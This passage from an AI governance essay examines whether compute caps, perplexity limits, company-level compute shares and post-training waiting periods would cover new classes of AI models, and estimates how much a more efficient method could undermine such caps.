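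Somebody would have to notice the danger first. The drafters expect the coalition to learn about progress in algorithms from medium-sized runs, but those runs can't reveal much about a method that the whitelist excludes. Small runs go unreported, so the coalition would have to rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. The drafters think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Their estimate seems reasonable for deep learning, the neural-network approach behind today's leading systems, but a new method could come from people whom nobody had thought to interview.

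*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its proposed agreement would probably need an update, and could become much harder to enforce, if a new approach needed far fewer chips. The drafters expect approaches other than deep learning to use much less compute, and they say the agreement "would not be robust to their success". They cite this as one reason for restricting research, along with both steady and occasional sudden gains in efficiency. They nonetheless consider the draft sufficient if governments adopt it soon, while powerful models still need thousands of specialised chips.

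### Three other compute caps

Other proposed compute caps have simpler rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight plans for international AI agreements. These plans include the draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a 2025 proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The table below lists the measures from that comparison that are most relevant to a new method, and adds how each proposal might apply to such a method.

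| Proposal | Approval before a run starts | Controls on chips | Likely response to a new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Yes | Limits on speed and networking; remote shutdown | Keep it out of monitored runs until it is on the whitelist; extend research limits |
| Miotti and colleagues | Yes, with licences for developers or users | Remote shutdown | Refuse approval or a licence |
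| Aguirre | Yes, with licences for developers or users | Limits on networking; remote shutdown | Refuse approval or a licence; lower the compute limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None listed | Limits on networking; licences built into the chip | Test the resulting models, then adjust the compute limit |

Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals both require approval before training, which gives an official a chance to see a new method before anyone uses it on a large scale. An official who distrusted the method could refuse the run. Koopmanschap and Barten record nothing like a whitelist in either proposal, so the decision would probably depend on the official's judgement. This is less harsh on inventors than automatic refusal, but it puts more pressure on the official, who may have to assess an unfamiliar technique while the company waits.

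Al Ramiah and colleagues rely more on hardware. Under one of their measures, a chip would work only while it has a valid licence. This limits any program run on the chip, so nobody has to decide which class of model the program belongs to. But the measure treats a promising new method the same as an ordinary one that uses as much compute. The capability tests meant to correct the threshold over time can't help with a new type of model until someone has built one.

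If relay training needed a hundredth of the usual compute, the agency that Aguirre proposes could in principle divide the limit by a hundred. Unless the agency could set a separate limit for relay training, the new limit would also apply to every other class, including those that the invention had not helped.

All four proposals become harder to enforce if a new method needs only a small cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how far the compute needed for a violation can fall before each kind of enforcement stops working. They expect tracking newly made chips to keep working fairly well, because only a few companies make the essential parts. Finding hidden chips gets much harder. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

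At full speed, even 10,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Many chips could be in places that governments don't know about. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown ones. A more efficient method could make some of these hidden clusters dangerous even if their owners bought no more chips.

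Koopmanschap and Barten studied only specialised AI chips and left open whether ordinary processors or home graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement. If a new method ran well on those, counting data-centre chips would be of little use.

### Limits on what companies do with their compute

In August 2026, AI Futures Project published four options for slowing the leading American developers. None limits the size of a training run. The first is a pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. This would stop training in every model class, but AI Futures intends it only as a stopgap until a less drastic rule is ready.

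Another option is to set shares of compute for different kinds of work. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors with access to the company's systems would check the split. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety work, so that it couldn't quietly develop better models and call that safety research. AI Futures prefers this publication requirement to having auditors decide what counts as safety research.

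The shares apply to any method, but they would hardly restrict a class that needs little compute. If a company owned a million H100s, its free 5 per cent would be 50,000 chips, which at full speed could perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for Evo 2 in about 11 hours. The company could put the whole share into an unfamiliar method if its usual one seemed too slow.

Under the same option, the government would measure the ability of new models and adjust the shares to match. AI Futures suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many tests. Nearly all of these tests require a model to answer questions or write code, so a world model that produced only video would get no score, however good it was. Unless the government added suitable tests, it would have no signal to tighten the rules.

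Another option is to limit which models a company may use to automate its own AI research. AI Futures suggests that a company wait about nine months after a model finishes training before using it this way. This rule would suit new methods unusually well, because an inspector would only need to know the model's age and what it was doing. The rule would not address other dangers, such as the harm a robot-control or protein model could do without ever helping with AI research.

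The last option is a maximum level of risk. Independent assessors would judge each company, and the law might require it to pose less than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe a month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would still create a risk of about 11 per cent. AI Futures regards this as the ideal system if officials run it well, but warns that risk assessment is subjective. Assessments would be most subjective for an immature class, because assessors would have few accidents, tests or earlier models to base an estimate on.

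A risk limit would encourage companies to try safer methods. AI Futures gives the example of an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient. A company might adopt it under a risk limit because it would lower the risk. A compute cap would discourage the switch, since the algorithm would use up the permitted compute much sooner.

### How a perplexity limit works

Jakub Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026 would limit how well a model learns to predict, rather than how much compute its developer uses. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes pre-training as building a predictor of a very large body of data. He thinks later techniques mostly bring out abilities the predictor already has, so he would tie limits to the predictor's quality.

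One advantage of a perplexity limit is that it can detect a more efficient way to train a language model. If relay training produced an excellent chatbot with a hundredth of the usual compute, the training run might fall below a compute cap, but a tester would immediately see the chatbot's low perplexity.

To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a piece of text that the model hasn't seen in training. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose that the text has four tokens and the recorded probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as a person choosing among four equally likely words. For N tokens the formula is

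perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Engineers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens. In this example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. A better model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

Pachocki's figures are close to that second value. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and the 0.76 of the model that began solving open mathematical problems corresponds to about 2.1. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, where perplexity is about 2, but he doesn't know what they will be. Because these differences are small, everyone would have to measure in exactly the same way.

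Perplexity scores are hard to compare even between language models, because developers split text into tokens differently. One model might treat "doorbell" as a single token and give it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another might split it into "door" and "bell" and give each part a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4, even though the probability of the whole word is still 1/16. Mint's *Explained* notes that a comparison requires the same data and the same way of splitting it. For ordinary text, a tester can correct for the splitting by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

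### Perplexity outside language models

No such correction makes the scores comparable across different kinds of data. A model guessing uniformly at random would have a perplexity of 4 on DNA, which has four letters, and 20 on proteins, which have twenty standard amino acids. If a DNA model matched GPT-3.5's perplexity of 2.7, that would not show whether the two were equally capable or equally dangerous.

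Robot-control models raise another difficulty because their scores can depend on the unit of length. A movement can have any length within a range, so the model may give a probability density, which is probability per unit of length. A density of 0.5 per centimetre is the same as 50 per metre, so switching from centimetres to metres changes the log score by about 4.6 without any change to the model. The gap between GPT-3.5 and the mathematical model is only 0.23. Some developers divide movements into tokens, which allows an ordinary perplexity score, but that score depends on how finely they divide the movements.

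Some world models don't assign probabilities to the data. The type that Yann LeCun favours predicts an internal description of the next scene, and the developer measures how far the prediction is from the description the model later forms. Because the model learns to make these descriptions during training, it could reach zero prediction error by giving every scene the same description, and it would have learned nothing. Logic engines usually don't assign probabilities to the data either.

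In principle, developers could choose a separate measure for each class of model and set a limit on it. They would then have to find out which abilities appear at which scores. OpenAI has years of such records for language models, but nobody has any for an immature class.

The recent history of language models shows how a perplexity limit can miss progress from a new method. In 2024, OpenAI began releasing reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges that the method drastically increased the models' abilities without lowering perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's score, it would have allowed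 nearly all the progress between the two models.

Pachocki lists other weaknesses. No model can predict a text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach that score, a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability, so the gaps between successive limits would have to shrink. Results also depend on the text chosen. OpenAI's current figures use its own code as the text, which Pachocki considers a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data they were trained on. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

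These objections are serious for a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki's proposal also includes "other measurements", which he doesn't specify. For models that don't predict text, the limit would depend almost entirely on those measurements.

### Altman and Brockman's version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They want limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

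A limit set relative to people could apply to any model class because it doesn't depend on how a system works. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman and Brockman's admission that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". The measure they name is again perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

The emphasis on monitoring could block some new classes of model or exempt them. Developers now monitor language models partly by reading the models' written reasoning, and world models and most robot-control models produce nothing comparable. If every developer had to prove that it could monitor its systems, some new methods might fail that requirement at the start, even while they were too weak to do much harm. If the requirement applied only at a certain perplexity, it would never cover a model without a perplexity score.

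The essay relies on an agreement among companies and doesn't give anyone the job of deciding which reading is correct. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the essay leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. So a company with an unusual method could announce that the limit didn't apply to its models.

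### Amodei's waiting period and safety standards

Amodei published his own plan on the same day. He wants legislation, and regards OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of ability, according to Diario TI. His outline has five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in some detail:

- Companies assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model, when they begin to use it internally and when they release it.
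- A government agency, or an outside body with its approval, tests and audits models, and the authorities can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Safety and security standards rise with a model's ability, and the authorities can stop the training or use of a model that falls short.

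None of these principles mentions a type of model or an amount of compute. They apply to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier of ability, so how early the law reached relay training would depend largely on who had invented it. If one of those companies tried relay training, the evaluators inside it might well learn of the method while it was still an experiment. A start-up with the same idea would probably be outside the rules until its models approached the frontier, and by then the method might already work well.

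It is also unclear how Amodei's rules would treat a specialised system. A protein model may be the best at its one task but far behind any chatbot at everything else, and lawmakers would have to decide whether its developer was near the frontier. If they looked only at general ability, the most dangerous biological models could be exempt.

The rising safety standards avoid the main weakness of a fixed compute cap, which is that a company can escape it by using a more efficient method. They are easiest to apply once evaluators have a model to test. To stop a training run in advance, an authority would have to forecast what the finished model could do, and for a new class of model that forecast would be a guess.

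Critics say the plan permits too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts expect that it won't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Casar repeated his call for an outright ban on AI that people can't control. His bill, described earlier, bans systems based on what they can do, so it would also cover a new method. But officials would face the same problem of judging a system before anyone had built it.

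Amodei's waiting period requires only a way to recognise a large jump in ability after training, not such a forecast. Under his proposal, a company that had trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor, unless the regulator extended the wait. AI Futures would make the company wait about nine months. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, during which it may still use a model for safety and security research if it has judged the model safe for internal use. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

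All these periods begin when training ends. That works as well for a world model, a robot-control model or relay training as for a chatbot, but not for a system that keeps learning after release, because its training never ends. Lawmakers would have to start the period at some other point, such as each time the system's test scores rose by a set amount. For a new kind of system, they would first have to agree on the tests.

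## How could an uncovered class undo a cap?

A cap that leaves out a model class can fail even if every developer obeys it, because developers may build in the exempt class what the cap forbids elsewhere. On the loophole argument, the cap itself makes this more likely, in four steps:

1. The cap makes exempt classes more valuable, since developers can still improve them freely.
2. Money and researchers move into those classes.
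3. With more money and people, an immature class matures sooner than it otherwise would.
4. By the time officials want to cover the class, companies and users depend on it and resist.

No government has adopted a binding cap on AI, so nobody has observed the whole sequence. The evidence comes from related cases and is stronger for some steps than for others.

A cap makes an exemption more valuable only if the exempt class can do the work of the capped one. A diffusion text model could replace an ordinary chatbot almost completely, so its developers would gain a great deal from an exemption. A weather model can't write software at any size. World models are harder to judge, because nobody knows whether LeCun is right that they lead to broad ability. The pressure to use an exemption also depends on what else companies can do with their chips. The draft treaty described earlier would let them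 keep running existing models, so a data centre built for training could still earn money without the exemption.

The idea that a cap would push money and researchers into an uncovered class is mostly conjecture. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggested that if larger pre-training runs stopped producing better models, researchers might leave the big laboratories to start their own, and investors might spread their money over many risky projects. A cap could have a similar effect. But Caputo also gives a reason to expect smaller investments. Large companies can justify spending billions because scaling laws make the returns fairly predictable, and an immature class has no established scaling law. LeCun left Meta to work on world models when no cap was in force, so a cap wouldn't necessarily be the cause of similar moves later.

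Some evidence suggests that extra compute could make a class mature sooner. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that growing compute budgets, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. Budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If this explanation is right, developers could speed up an exempt class by giving it a lot of compute, but a class confined to small clusters would mature slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which similarly found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

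Resistance from companies is the best-documented step, though the evidence doesn't yet come from an exempt class. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He notes that AI companies already lobby against regulation, and that one has apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. He expects resistance to grow as business, the military and daily life depend more on AI, although job losses or misuse could lead the public to support restraints. Companies under the cap might also lobby to extend it to their exempt competitors.

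Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, social dependence as difficult to reverse, and the discovery of a far more efficient way to build AI as almost impossible to reverse. A government that deferred coverage might therefore overcome political opposition later and still be unable to undo what developers had learned in the meantime.

### How many years is a new class worth?

A simple formula gives the size of the problem. Suppose that a new class needs 1/k of the compute that existing models need for the same ability, and that ordinary progress divides the compute needed by r every year. After t years, ordinary progress has divided it by rᵗ. The new class is worth the number of years at which rᵗ equals k, so

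t = ln k ÷ ln r.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated both quantities. They collected the test results of about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year of publication. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8 a year, or roughly 3. They also estimated the effect of the transformer, a 2017 design that soon became the standard for language models. It cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. With r = 3, the transformer was worth

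ln 7.2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.8 years.

A class with k = 100 would be equivalent to 4.2 years of progress. The transformer figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7, which corresponds to 1.1 to 3.5 years.

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². If a new class of model had the transformer's advantage over older designs, a developer could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run with about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would be monitored but not banned. If the new class were 100 times as efficient (k = 100), the developer would need only 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring. Ordinary progress would take 4.2 years to achieve the hundredfold reduction in compute that the new class would bring at once.

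These results depend heavily on r, and estimates of it differ widely. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates it at about 1.6 when data and model size stay fixed. Gundlach and colleagues get about 2.1 from experiments and extrapolation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates between about 3 and 4, one of which is a guess by Amodei.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. It fits a line through the models that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model, and estimates progress of 16× to 60× a year. Some of this may reflect developers preparing their models for the tests. Barnett gives the range of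 estimates as 3× to 60×.

| Yearly factor r | What it measures | Worth of a class with k = 7.2 | Worth of a class with k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Fixed data and model size | 4.2 years | 9.8 years |
| 2.1 | Experiments, extrapolated to larger models | 2.7 years | 6.2 years |
| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 (rounded) | 1.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 16 | Pre-training and post-training, 2023–2025, low end | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |
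| 60 | Pre-training and post-training, 2023–2025, high end | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |

When r is high, a new class saves its developers little time, because ordinary models soon catch up. But such fast progress threatens the cap even without a new class. At an r of 60 a year, ordinary progress would cross the treaty's margin in about 13 months, even if the treaty covered every class. When r is low, a cap on known methods lasts longer and an uncovered class matters more.

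Limits on research could therefore make an exemption more valuable. If they reduced r for language models from 3 to 1.5, a class with k = 100 would be worth 11 years of language-model progress instead of four. If the treaty's research limits left out one promising class, its developers would have a long head start.

All these figures assume that the new class is held to the same ceiling as the others. A full exemption would also let its developers use more compute, so with enough chips they could undo the cap even if the class were less efficient than language models. A class that was ten times less efficient could match a language model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP by using 10²⁵. With the same 10²⁵ FLOP, a class with k = 100 could match a language model trained with 10²⁷, a thousand times the ceiling.

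### Why small experiments can mislead

The value of k can change with the amount of compute, although the formula treats it as constant. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries a kind of memory forward. They trained small models of both kinds, with up to about 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each needed to reach a given prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

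They then extended the curves to larger training runs. The advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The 2023 figure is for an early form of the transformer.

The advantage grows because the new class improves faster with added compute than the old one. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.08) for the old class and C^(−0.10) for the new one, where C is training compute. A new model then needs compute proportional to C^(0.08 ÷ 0.10), or C^0.8, to match an old model trained with compute C. The advantage k is the old model's compute divided by the new model's, so it grows in proportion to C^0.2. Each hundredfold increase in the old model's compute multiplies k by about 2.5.

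If officials defer coverage until a class looks important, they could test it on a small scale, find little advantage and wrongly conclude that it poses no threat to the cap. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse than existing ones on a small scale but better on a large one. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small sizes, so a small trial could have favoured LSTMs, which transformers later displaced.

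The two teams disagree about how strong the effect is. Ho and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage rose only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. But their statistical model assumes that the transformer lowers the error by a fixed proportion, so it was unlikely to show rapid growth. The other team's higher figures are also doubtful, because they extend a trend from very small models across several orders of magnitude, and a modest error in the LSTM's rate of improvement would change them a great deal.

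If the higher figures are roughly right, the formula understates the gain from a new class, because estimates of r already include the transformer's effect. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. Dividing by the transformer's 352 leaves a factor of about 9.5 for everything else, or about 1.2 times per year. On that reading, most progress came from one change of design, and ordinary improvements would have needed decades to match it. The team couldn't measure some improvements, such as better training data, so the true rate of ordinary progress is probably higher than 1.2.

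### Reasoning models as a test case

Reasoning models are the nearest thing to a real test, because much of their ability comes from post-training and the extra inference compute they use for each answer, both of which a count of training compute can miss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although it made the models much more expensive to run. With r = 3, that is 2.1 years of progress. *Beyond Training* gives a more extreme illustration, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses extra inference to match one trained with 10²⁶.

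Companies' shift to reasoning models partly supports the loophole argument. According to Caputo, several leading laboratories had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, and some researchers thought that good training text was running short. By January 2025, only months after the first signs of trouble, companies were already turning to reasoning models. The obstacle was technical, so the episode doesn't show how strongly a legal limit would redirect them.

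DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known model to fall below a legal threshold in this way. Its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That is 40 per cent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If reasoning is worth a tenfold increase in training compute, R1 was comparable to a conventional model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute.

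The EU's automatic presumption therefore did not cover R1, but other parts of the Act did. R1 generates text and took far more than 10²³ FLOP to train, so it meets the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, whatever its compute. The relevant rules were not yet in force when R1 appeared, so DeepSeek's release was not itself a case of evasion.

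R1 also depended on a large base model, DeepSeek-V3, and a compute count does include the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train it. On these rough estimates, three-quarters of the total compute had been used before the reasoning training began. If another developer started from a base model that took as much compute as GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the result would be above the EU's threshold before any reasoning training.

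That same January, Caputo doubted that the Act's wording on training compute could cover reasoning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 removed part of that doubt by counting compute used in post-training, though not in inference.

Caputo also argues that designation works well when officials can monitor a few leading companies. If many small firms could reach the frontier by different methods, the Commission might not have enough staff to find and assess all their models. The guidelines don't address this objection. The Commission had little need to search for R1, however, because it made headlines around the world within days.

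Other rules would have treated R1 differently. Its training used 4 per cent of California's compute threshold, and California has no power to designate models below that threshold. The draft treaty would have banned R1, since its training used four times the compute the treaty allows. Much of the loophole in this case came from where the threshold was set and the lack of a power to designate. Specialised models, which the Commission can't designate, would escape the EU's rules more easily than R1.

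A cap on training compute would not limit improvements that need no further training. A company could hold its training compute constant and get better answers by using more compute for inference. Caputo points out that firms with many chips would keep their advantage if progress came this way, so governments would still have a bottleneck to regulate. Barnett likewise thinks that dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large clusters.

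### Would control of chips be enough?

A critic of the loophole argument can reply that the definition of a class matters less than control of the chips. If training a new class of model still takes thousands of chips, a government that controls large clusters can stop a dangerous run without deciding what kind of model it would produce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that large training sites are easier to detect because they use a lot of power, and that governments can restrict access to advanced chips. The draft treaty's rule for clusters larger than sixteen H100s applies whether or not they run language models.

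The definition of a class would still matter inside those facilities. Barnett would allow some training runs there, such as small ones and those for narrow, safe purposes, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. It also recognises only that a computer is training a model, so if world models were exempt, inspectors would need another way to tell them from language models.

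Better tools may come too late. A chip that reliably counted its own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become common, for a total of about five and a half to eight years. At r = 3, ordinary progress would use up the treaty's hundredfold margin in 4.2 years.

Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model trained below the threshold must be harmless. A dramatically more efficient class of models could break both conditions, although he calls this possibility more speculative than the others he considers. Steady progress in algorithms could do the same more slowly. Large numbers of untracked chips would also weaken the first condition, as would better methods for training one model across many small clusters.

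If a new class needed 100 times less compute (k = 100), sixteen H100s could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a week instead of two years. A single H100 could do so in a week if the compute needed fell by another factor of 16, or 1,600 in all. If ordinary progress cut the compute needed threefold each year (r = 3), reaching that point would take 6.7 years from today's methods but only 2.5 years from the new class. At r = 60, it would take about 22 months and eight months, respectively. Barnett thinks compute-based limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

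An uncovered class of models is more likely to undo a cap if it can become very efficient without large experiments. The University of Chicago review suggests this would be difficult, as do Gundlach and colleagues, who warn that limits on compute could slow both the discovery and the use of new algorithms. This is the best evidence for relying on chip controls, but it comes from deep learning and may not hold for other approaches. The draft treaty predicts that other approaches will need much less compute, but it gives no figure for the saving.

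Chip control also becomes much harder after someone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest public models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted such a model could not reliably prove to other countries that no copy remained. If an exempt class produced a dangerous model, extending the cap to that class afterward could stop further training but would not stop people from using that model.

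Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips are too many. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places and pay for better monitoring tools. They could do all this without classifying any models. He also thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research, ideally aimed only at work that increases general AI capabilities. Officials would then have to judge whether research on each immature class does that.

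## What is lost by covering a class too early?

Covering every class from the start would close the loophole, but it would also limit systems that nobody understands well. People who favor waiting doubt that officials can choose a sensible limit for an immature class, and they worry about the damage a bad limit could do before anyone corrected it.

### A measure borrowed from language models

A FLOP limit is a useful guide to danger only if drafters know what models of a given class can do at different amounts of compute. A limit taken from language models and applied to another class may ban the safer system and permit the more dangerous one. For example, the draft treaty's ceiling would ban Evo 2, despite its developers' precautions with viral genomes, but permit MegaSyn, which proposed nerve agents.

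Hooker (2024) made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. At the time, she headed the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her case to policymakers. The company had an interest in the outcome, though much of her evidence is public.

Hooker compared the training compute of notable AI systems released between 2010 and 2024 and found that systems for vision, biology and image generation had generally used far less than the largest language models. Among language models, one that covers many languages needs more compute to do equally well in each, so a single threshold could penalise developers for serving more people.

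Hooker also offers evidence that the relation between compute and ability can change quickly. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. She expects a future design to upset today's scaling laws as thoroughly as deep neural networks upset earlier ones.

She also lists small language models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against a FLOP limit than they look, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. By the usual estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as many tokens.

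A government could set a separate threshold for each class, but Hooker points out that it would then have to get every figure right. Her example is the biological threshold in Biden's order. She saw no sign that models near or above it were much more dangerous than their predecessors, so it may have been too low. But there was no agreed test of how dangerous such models were, which weakens her judgement.

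Hooker would prefer a threshold that moves automatically to cover a fixed top share of each year's models, along with an index of several risk measures. Both would be awkward to apply to an immature class. If developers released eight world models in a year, the top 10 per cent would be less than one model. The index would need tests that don't exist yet.

### Replies to Hooker

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied within weeks that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and would use it only as an initial filter. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which precautions it needed. If the model proved safe, the developer could drop any precautions it had already taken.

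One general principle is that a crude measure should trigger light and provisional duties, while a more precise one can justify stricter duties. This is a good argument for a reporting threshold but not for a cap on an immature class, because a cap is a final decision based on the crudest measure available. If the cap stops a developer from building a model, no later test of that model can show that the decision was wrong.

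Heim and Koessler also limit their claim to general-purpose models and leave specialised ones mainly to other rules. They tie compute to ability only for a given model design and training method, so their argument gives little support to applying one class's compute threshold to another. They accept stricter compute-based duties when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies, but a threshold that high would miss most immature classes.

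*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also argues that a registration rule that covers too much makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork, whereas a rule that stops developers from releasing models needs a careful comparison of costs and benefits, and criteria that officials can change. The paper adds that compute may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well. That supports using compute for language models, where it has some record of success. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Neither argument shows that compute would identify the most dangerous protein model or robot-control model.

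Later work has added to Hooker's doubts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it problematic to assume that the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP line separates high-risk models from lower-risk ones. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers whether a threshold could include the compute a model uses after release. The same model would then be above or below the line depending on how each customer used it. The gains from extra inference compute also level off unless researchers find new ways to use that compute, so most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model at GPT-4's level. Nobody knows where the gains would level off for an immature class.

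### How an early limit can hold back a field

A cap can keep a class immature by stopping the experiments that would show how it scales. If a government had capped language models at 10²² FLOP before GPT-3, researchers could not have observed the jump in arithmetic ability at about twice that amount. They would have had to guess from smaller models, which gave little sign of it. A government that promised to revise such a cap once the class had a good scaling record might never get that record.

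Early rules can also change what developers build. To avoid the EU's general-purpose rules, a developer of world models might choose a design that predicts scenes in an abstract internal form instead of as video, even though its predictions would be harder to inspect. Biden's order similarly gave biologists a reason to keep biological sequences below half of their training data.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that rules on how people may use AI write today's assumptions into law, and so can outlaw good ideas that nobody has had yet. Bommasani and colleagues also worry about early choices, but conclude that governments should assess risks and plan safeguards early. Both views allow an early rule that is broad and easy to revise. They are strongest as objections to a detailed rule, such as the draft treaty's list of permitted training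 methods.

An early limit would fall heavily on small organisations, such as the non-profit institute that released Evo 2 and the start-up that released ESM3. A large company can move its engineers to another class of model, while a laboratory with a single method may have to close. Fixed costs also take a larger share of small budgets. A $2 million compliance bill would take a fifth of a $10 million research budget but 0.02 per cent of a $10 billion one. Much depends on where the limit starts, since the draft treaty's free band below 10²² FLOP would spare most small experiments.

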